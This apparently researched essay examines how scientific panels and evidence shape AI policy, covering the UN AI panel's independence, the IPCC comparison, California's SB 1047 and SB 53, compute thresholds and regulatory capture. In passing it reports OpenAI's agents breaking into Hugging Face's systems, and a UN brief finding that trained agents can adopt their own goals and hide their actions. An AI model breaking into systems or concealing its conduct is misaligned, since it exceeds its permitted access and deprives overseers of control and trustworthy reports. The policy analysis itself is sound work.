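The UN set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and people who design AI panels often borrow from it. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts picks the authors for their knowledge and to balance regions, genders and disciplines. As Bommasani describes it, the authors settle disagreements by discussion, not by vote. If they still disagree, they use standard terms to say how likely a claim is, so that "likely" always means a probability of at least 66%. They can also set out rival interpretations side by side.

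After several rounds of outside review, governments approve the climate panel's Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can edit it, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Countries are then not supposed to reopen the summary in climate negotiations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this approval the panel's sharpest independence problem in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Approving the summaries probably also makes them hard for governments to disown.

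Seeking consensus may also lead authors to leave out or play down extreme possibilities, because they agree most easily on expected outcomes that they can quantify. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel that reported only what all its members accept would therefore say the least about these risks, even though some members fear them more than any others.

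The climate panel also takes six to seven years to complete each full assessment, according to Oweke. On that schedule, work on an AI report published in 2026 would have begun by 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report was the first large attempt to do something similar for AI. It began at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the 2025 edition came out at the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, led the 96 experts who worked on it, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN.

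The report's main purpose is to gather evidence and identify where scientists agree. It leaves the choice of policy to governments. Its authors could use work that had not been peer reviewed, and they judged sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Allowing such work suits a field where much of the important evidence appears on company websites, but it makes readers depend more on the authors' judgment.

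One point of agreement in the report was that people should judge the danger of openly available AI by its marginal risk. A year later, marginal risk was the central question in the June dispute over Fable.

The British government commissioned the report and gave Bengio authority over its scope and its choice of writers. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes a £720,000 contract that the government awarded without competition to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded. The government chose Mila because the report needed researchers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see it, or at least a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

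### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel must report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It can also write shorter briefs on urgent subjects, but it may not set rules or prescribe policy.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, 2026). At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

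Governments had argued about how much say they should have in the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which states could guide the panel's administration, and more influence over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides compromised on a vague resolution that didn't explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure. In the climate panel, all member states together decide its rules of procedure, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

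| | Climate panel | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | One year |
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau of experts, from nominations by governments and organisations | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line, but scientists can veto edits | The panel itself |
| How members' disagreements appear | Standard terms for likelihood, and sometimes rival interpretations | A note that "no member endorses every point" |
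| Members' interests | Members declare them in confidence to a standing committee | Members declare them, but the declarations are not public |

Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the AI panel's text. The UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which clearly rules out review by UN staff but less clearly rules out review by member states.

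Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a compromise. Experts without direct ties to industry or governments would write the report, and a council of 40 states would review it. States could add dissenting footnotes, and a two-thirds majority could change the wording. No single government could have blocked a finding about its own companies, but two-thirds of the council could have rewritten it. The design that the UN chose avoids this risk but has weaker government support. The US, where most of the companies that the panel writes about are based, voted against appointing the panel's members before they had written anything.

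### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The report mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on. It covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. Mila explains that the panel made no recommendations because it wanted to avoid becoming politicised, and that it found the evidence on AI's economic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions.

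Some critics found the report too cautious to be useful. The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, called it "a citation collage", with 386 references and only three months of drafting. Bengio himself has noted that a layer of "policy-options" is missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. A legislator who accepts that safeguards are falling behind still has to work out which law would help, and the companies' lobbyists will try to influence that choice.

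Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. It resembles the definitions used by the OECD and the EU, but puts less emphasis on the people who design and build the systems. Salvaggio thinks the panel was trying to be neutral, but that its definition hides who is accountable. The panel's forty experts came from many countries and may have found it easiest to agree on a definition that offended nobody. They didn't ignore the companies' responsibility, since elsewhere in the report they blamed harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". But the definition still matters because lawmakers often copy definitions.

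More seriously, Tucker and colleagues object that the panel presented a broad consensus, although its mandate includes documenting where scientists differ. The panel noted only that no member endorsed every point, so an official can't tell whether one member doubted a claim or nineteen did. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to inequality and other harms of existing systems. The emphasis matches the research interests of some of the best-known members. Tucker and colleagues don't question those members' integrity, and the emphasis may well be right, but the panel didn't explain how it ranked the subjects.

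The panel's biggest advantage over the climate panel is speed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, too late for the preliminary report to cover. The panel responded on 21 September with its first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control either.

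The panel released that brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke notes that briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The timing made the brief highly relevant, which probably justified some loss of credibility. The panel can use its annual report, due in May 2027, to correct any errors in the brief.

### Evidence that companies hold

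An AI panel has much less independent evidence to draw on than climate scientists, who can take most of their measurements without asking an oil company. The UN panel's mandate is to review existing research, so it can't demand a company's training records. For the Hugging Face incident, it had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators made available.

The panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers, or from groups close to them, without saying how it corrected for these sources' interests.

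According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, for example, the panel's discussion of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities cites two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme for defenders. If so, the panel chose its sources badly, since the UK AI Security Institute had run its own tests of the same model.

A panel could reduce this problem without new powers by stating beside each important claim who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test. Officials would then see at once which findings depend on a company's word.

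### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

Four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing.

Other public records also show ties between the panel and AI money. Tucker and colleagues list its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Omidyar Network has bought Anthropic shares. The panel named these funders but gave no amounts or conditions, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any of them. (Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published this criticism and disclosed the grant.)

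Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to Oweke. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft.

Bengio's tie is less direct. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that has received a grant of up to £697,756 from the UK's Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, but the British government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and the money went to LawZero, not to him. Kahl, who traced these connections, presents them as questions for the institutions, not accusations against Bengio.

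None of this necessarily breaks the panel's rules. Members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but the published rule doesn't bar anyone who has such an interest. Kahl adds that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating members and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, where a member stays out of a particular discussion. A member would break the rules only by hiding an interest or by taking part after agreeing not to.

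Outsiders can't check for either, because the declarations aren't public. The UN's *Panel Members* page gives short biographies and job titles. The published rule applies to members, not to the panel's donors, so it wouldn't cover the Omidyar grant.

Other bodies are stricter. The EU's rules call for experts on its own scientific panel on AI to be independent of any company that provides AI models, which would exclude employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps its declarations confidential, as the UN's AI panel does, but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish full declarations and set up such a committee, with rules on recusal. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect a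 donor's money to a particular report.

The panel's conclusions so far don't suggest that it protects AI companies. It wrote that their safeguards are falling behind and that their training methods can produce agents that deceive people. The ties to donors, if they have any effect, could just as easily lead the panel to exaggerate catastrophic risk. A report's content can't settle whether such ties influenced it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* recognises that allegations of bias can undermine a panel's report however competent its members are. That risk is reason enough to publish the declarations.

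Officials should also notice how often the same people serve on these bodies. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Each body had good reasons to want him, but if all four give a government the same warning, it has not heard from four independent sources. Kahl suggests that each institution should consider an expert's other roles where those roles affect the job it is offering, rather than assume that another institution has done so.

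### The proposal to use NeurIPS

Bommasani wants a much larger group of scientists involved. He separates three jobs: producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He thinks the International AI Safety Report does the second job well, and that in 2025 nobody was doing the third, though he wrote the paper before the UN panel existed. He proposes NeurIPS for that job, which had over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024 and more prestige among AI researchers than any government summit.

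He proposes starting with trials that need few resources. A standing working group would meet throughout the year, a special track would invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and the conference would hold debates on open questions, with surveys of researchers before and after.

He suggests two subjects on which regulators need answers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful models by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers defend thresholds of this kind, some think computing power is a poor guide to danger, and others would use it only alongside other measures. Scientists could compare how well each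 measure predicts risk and what it costs to collect, and leave politicians to decide how much burden companies should bear.

Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. He would also limit the conference to questions that need scientific expertise, such as which tests to trust, and exclude the question of whether governments should regulate AI at all. That limit would be hard to maintain in practice, because once a law refers to the state of the art, endorsing one test can cost a company a great deal of money.

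Others doubt that AI researchers can agree on anything important, since some researchers expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years while others consider it a normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. The consensus on marginal risk only partly supports him, because it didn't settle the June dispute.

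Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding, many of its attendees and some of its leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts in paper review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, and the conference has no similar way to avoid its dependence on industry money. Open participation would also let a company send hundreds of employees to a debate about which tests the law should require of it. The surveys are the safest part of the plan to try first, provided the organisers ask who pays each respondent and publish company staff's answers separately.

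## How findings reach officials and laws

A scientific panel's report has no effect until an official or a legislator acts on it. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Ho, 2025) warns that it is "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy, though this may seem self-evident. Findings reach government by several routes, and on each route somebody decides which findings get through. The decision-maker may be a minister who sets an institute's mission, a governor who picks the experts, or a company that writes the first draft of a bill.

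### Government AI institutes

Findings reach officials most directly through a government institute, whose staff can test a model and brief those who have to decide about it. Companies control the institute's access to unreleased models, ministers control its budget and mission, and the government decides which results to publish.

Governments have changed what they want from these institutes. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and refocused it on how to run evaluations well. The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

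*Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It advises evaluators to compare a sample of the computer's marks with human judgements, because people who automate tests are tempted to measure whatever is easy to score. It also warns that a badly prompted model can look less capable than it is.

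This is sound advice, but it covers the easier tests. The guide leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. Governments have so far agreed less on methods in these areas, although they need agreement there more. The dispute over Fable was about safeguards, and the UK institute's most important test of Mythos Preview involved an agent attacking a network.

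### Hearings and public comments

Legislators choose the subjects and witnesses for their hearings, so a finding may go unheard unless someone is invited to present it. At the first of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, in May 2023, two of the three witnesses were from companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The third was Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses this series, which later included hearings on election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

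Company witnesses often know things that legislators need to hear. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who remembered a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer, and legislators had to separate the two.

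Anyone can comment on a rule that a US federal agency proposes, and the agency must consider the comments. But companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources that commenters cited, then compared different kinds of commenter.

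Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. About half of the cited research had not been peer reviewed, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of the self-citations.

So companies don't seem to be using this channel heavily. But Tran and colleagues left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and citation counts don't measure the quality of the evidence. Companies can also tell officials what they know in private meetings, where they don't need to cite anything.

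### Fellows and borrowed staff

Congressional offices have little money for technical experts, so outside organisations sometimes pay for fellows to work in them. Organisations can also lend their own staff to government, which is called secondment. Von Knebel writes in a policy brief for Mila that secondments can build expertise, but that people may move back and forth between regulators and the industry they regulate.

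A public dispute over donor-funded fellows working on AI policy began in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) on fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, some of whom worked in congressional offices that dealt with AI. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention towards catastrophic risks and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also thought strict licensing, a remedy popular among people worried about catastrophe, would help the leading AI companies, to which the donors had ties.

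Horizon replied that it does not lobby. Supporters of such programmes can also argue that the fellows answer to the legislators they work for, and that an office without its own expert will have to ask a lobbyist. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no funding unless a third party pays.

AI companies also fund fellows. In December 2023 Bordelon reported on congressional staff working on AI who were funded by companies including Google and Microsoft. The former staffer Wei and colleagues interviewed said extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. If so, company-funded fellows may make rules milder, while critics of Horizon expect its fellows to make rules stricter or aim them at the wrong harms.

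Both sides may be right. A legislator can ignore a fellow's advice, but the funder has already influenced which experts are available, much as the drug companies in Holman and Bruner's model favoured researchers with convenient methods. No published study seems to have compared bills from offices with and without such fellows, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### California's route from a veto to a law

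California is the best-documented case of a government commissioning experts and then legislating. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to require developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. According to Bustamante, Wiener amended the bill in August on industry advice and dropped a proposed state division for frontier models. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

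Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". In a press release from California Senate District 11, Wiener denied that the bill lacked such a basis.

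When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work on the problem with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, other researchers and "industry leaders", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, of Stanford, later led the working group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Newsom therefore chose the people who would advise on a replacement for the bill he had rejected. Li had also criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

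Several members had industry ties. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) called Li an "AI scholar and entrepreneur". She had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047. Chayes had worked at Microsoft for over 20 years. Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models.

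The group's report is Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its author list gives their university and think-tank posts "for identification purposes only", with a note that they worked independently of those institutions. The list doesn't include these start-ups or any shareholdings, so a reader who wanted to judge the authors' interests would have had to look them up.

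The report doesn't appear to have been written to protect the industry. It cites tobacco and oil companies, which withheld what they knew about their products' dangers, to argue for independent checks on AI companies' claims. It also describes growing evidence that AI could help novices make weapons. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the draft's reviewers.

The group published that draft in March 2025 and received over 60 responses. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version, published in June, summarises the responses without naming who made which point, so outsiders can't connect a change in the text to a company that asked for it.

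The group took no position on any bill. Wiener had introduced a new one, SB 53, in January 2025, and he expanded it after the group's report came out. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with the text of the law, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

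| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish more about their safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for researchers who find flaws | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not admit any. Researchers get no new protection |
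| Whistleblower rules could cover contractors, and dangers that break no law | The law covers catastrophic dangers even if no law is broken, but protects only employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public may also report |
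| Training compute should not be the only test of which models a law covers | The law covers developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations. The fullest duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| Officials should be able to update thresholds, or replace them | The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year |

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" are key instruments for transparency. The law's opening section repeats the sentence almost word for word but omits "third-party evaluations".

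According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which explains much of the difference. Among other changes, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential.

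The revenue test goes against the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who had warned against ordinary measures of company size because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. But they also wrote that a threshold should suit the purpose of the law, and legislators wanted to spare smaller companies the burden, though they acknowledged in the law's text that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future.

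Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### How training compute became a legal threshold

The 10^26 figure in both Californian bills had come from research and an earlier federal order. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, data and parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

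operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

so a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion word fragments, needs about 10^26 operations. If bigger training runs produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, computing power is a rough guide to which models need attention.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. That October, President Biden's executive order used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that the think tank RAND had helped shape these reporting requirements and had received over $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. The EU's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower,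 at 10^25, though no experiment had shown that danger begins at either number.

Regulators liked computing power as a legal threshold for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training, so they know early whether a law will apply to them. There are accepted ways to measure it, and the owner of a data centre may be able to confirm the figure. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with a New York law that left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, which may have let many avoid it.

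But the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. It doesn't reflect who uses the model or for what. It also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers, which developers can increase to get better results. And training methods keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the American threshold.

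The choice of threshold also matters commercially. One European researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the AI Act's threshold so that it would cover fewer models.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that computing power works best, if at all, as an easy first filter, followed by a closer look at what a model can do and how widely people use it. The AI Act lets the EU's regulator also consider test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models below the computing threshold. California kept a computing threshold but required a yearly review of it.

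Trump's order of June 2026 uses tests of cyber abilities instead. These come closer to measuring the danger, but no one can run them until the developer has a model to test.

### Outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

Laws often leave the technical details to standards or codes of practice. Whoever writes those details can decide how much a legal duty requires in practice, and companies can usually send more people to the drafting meetings than anyone else.

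The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

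The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators without explaining what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, and receive little other information. This might do for a minor update.
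- At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information about it. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- At the highest level, they can examine everything inside the model and retrain it for their tests. This might suit a very large jump in capability, or a case in which the result will decide whether the company releases the model.

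The time evaluators get with a model also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access can reveal abilities that a short test misses or correct a false alarm, but it takes up company staff's time and increases the risk of leaks. Until the Commission or a court defines "appropriate", a company can offer the lowest level of access and argue that it has complied.

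The Commission can also run its own evaluations. Its draft rules of March 2026 would let it demand a model's weights (its learned parameters) and any access the company's employees have. It could also make the company switch off logging that might reveal what the Commission was testing. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomes these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on large-scale risks from AI.

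Uuk is less happy with the rules for the experts whom the Commission would appoint. Under the draft, the Commission would consider their contracts with AI companies over the previous 12 months, but not research grants or free computing power, and the experts wouldn't have to declare their interests. The Commission wouldn't have to publish their findings either. Even so, Uuk, whose group wants strict oversight, would let people join straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others are qualified.

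### Bills in Congress and a draft from Anthropic

In the US, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would give evaluators quite different jobs:

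- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, so an evaluation could decide whether the release goes ahead.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would not need a company's invitation, as METR did at Anthropic.
- Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no federal pass mark to test against.

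Companies and campaigners also write bills and look for a legislator to introduce them. The legislator can change anything, but whoever wrote the bill chooses the definitions and the starting point. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought this early stage might be the most important, because it "fixes what [a draft] law looks like".

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety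 bill after a safety backlash*.

After the June ban, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a court involved. A court could protect any developer from an arbitrary order. But evidence of catastrophic risk often stays uncertain until late, so a judge might not accept it in time. Without licensing, a company could also hire whichever evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

A company is entitled to tell legislators what law it wants, and its engineers may notice problems that congressional staff would miss. The bigger concern is that the draft was secret until it leaked, so other experts couldn't identify what it left out and the public couldn't compare it with Anthropic's calls for stronger oversight.

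### What 17 interviews show about regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues tried to find out how far such influence goes. They define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A harmful law that no company asked for therefore doesn't count, nor does a beneficial law that companies successfully lobbied for.

They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. Nobody from a company developing general-purpose AI took part. The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

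| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding details of a model | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would get rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, although public debate often centres on that fear. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

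The counts show what these experts considered important, not how much each channel changed policy. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have affected their answers. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the laws discussed here had come into force. The study also covered only companies, so it can't show whether donors or campaign groups have similar influence. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the study.

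Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much harsher view in a newer paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They count 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common kinds involve shaping public debate, and breaking laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But their count doesn't show how many attempts to influence policy succeeded, and under Wei and colleagues' definition, a failed attempt isn't capture.

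### Proving that a finding caused a rule

The same difficulty applies to research that people approve of. To show that a finding caused a rule, someone would have to know what officials would have done without it. Political scientists have looked for evidence of influence by comparing comments on proposed rules with the final versions. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had left the binding text unchanged. Agencies often cite comments they reject because doing so helps them defend the rule in court.

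SB 53 is unusually well documented, but the report's influence on it is still hard to isolate. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so the legislature wanted these measures before the working group met. Wiener may have used the report mainly to win over Newsom, who had commissioned it, which would be closer to what Weiss calls symbolic use. Newsom may have signed because of the report, because the new bill was much milder, or because a leading AI company supported it.

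The clearest sign of direct influence is a minor clause in SB 53. It requires the Department of Technology to consider three points when it reviews the law's definitions: how early a developer can know that a threshold applies, how easy the threshold is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues had already proposed judging thresholds by the same three points, in the same order, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

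The origin of the compute threshold is less clear. Biden's order used 10^26, a figure researchers had suggested three months earlier, but the researchers and the officials may both have taken it from the same conversations. Few people recorded why they preferred that figure to another. California's next decision should be easier to trace, because the Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. If the department advises replacing the compute threshold, legislators will have to accept or ignore that advice in public.

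## How much evidence a rule should require

Lawmakers seldom have all the evidence they want when they decide on a rule. If they act early, they may burden companies and users to prevent a harm that would never have happened. If they wait, the harm may happen before they act, and some harms can't be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, evidence about new risks arrives slowly, and companies hold much of it.

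Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was partly an argument for waiting, because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that ideally nobody would ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe, so lawmakers who insist on it can act only after one has happened, which is too late.

### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, 17 academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they didn't define either phrase. They also asked for a blueprint, agreed in advance, that would match possible events to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help amateurs build a weapon might still agree on what to do if one does.

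In July 2025 the same 17 people, joined by three more who had worked on the California report, published a longer article in the journal Science. They first note that health officials usually count trials or observational data as evidence, while economic officials also accept theoretical forecasts. For AI, they ask for evidence that is credible and helps an official decide what to do, without choosing between these standards, and so they favour studies of marginal risk. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues explicitly counted predictions and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. One example was the internet, whose early design choices persisted even as risks emerged.

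Medicine has a formal system for grading evidence, and AI policy has nothing as well established. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows why that matters with the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers cite high GPQA scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning, but the scores only show that a model can answer such questions. An official who accepts the bigger claim might restrict a safe system or worry too little about an unsafe one.

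The Science article separates harms AI already causes, such as scams and biased output, from risks with only partial evidence, such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The evidence on hacking changed within a year, after the UK institute tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The article's main proposal is that governments should use policy to get evidence sooner:

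- They should encourage testing before release. Testers should say who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad results.
- They should require large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices.
- They should collect reports of harm after release, as the US cybersecurity agency does for computer incidents.
- They should protect outsiders who test models in good faith. Researchers often have to break a model's safeguards to study misuse, which violates most companies' terms and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for such protection.
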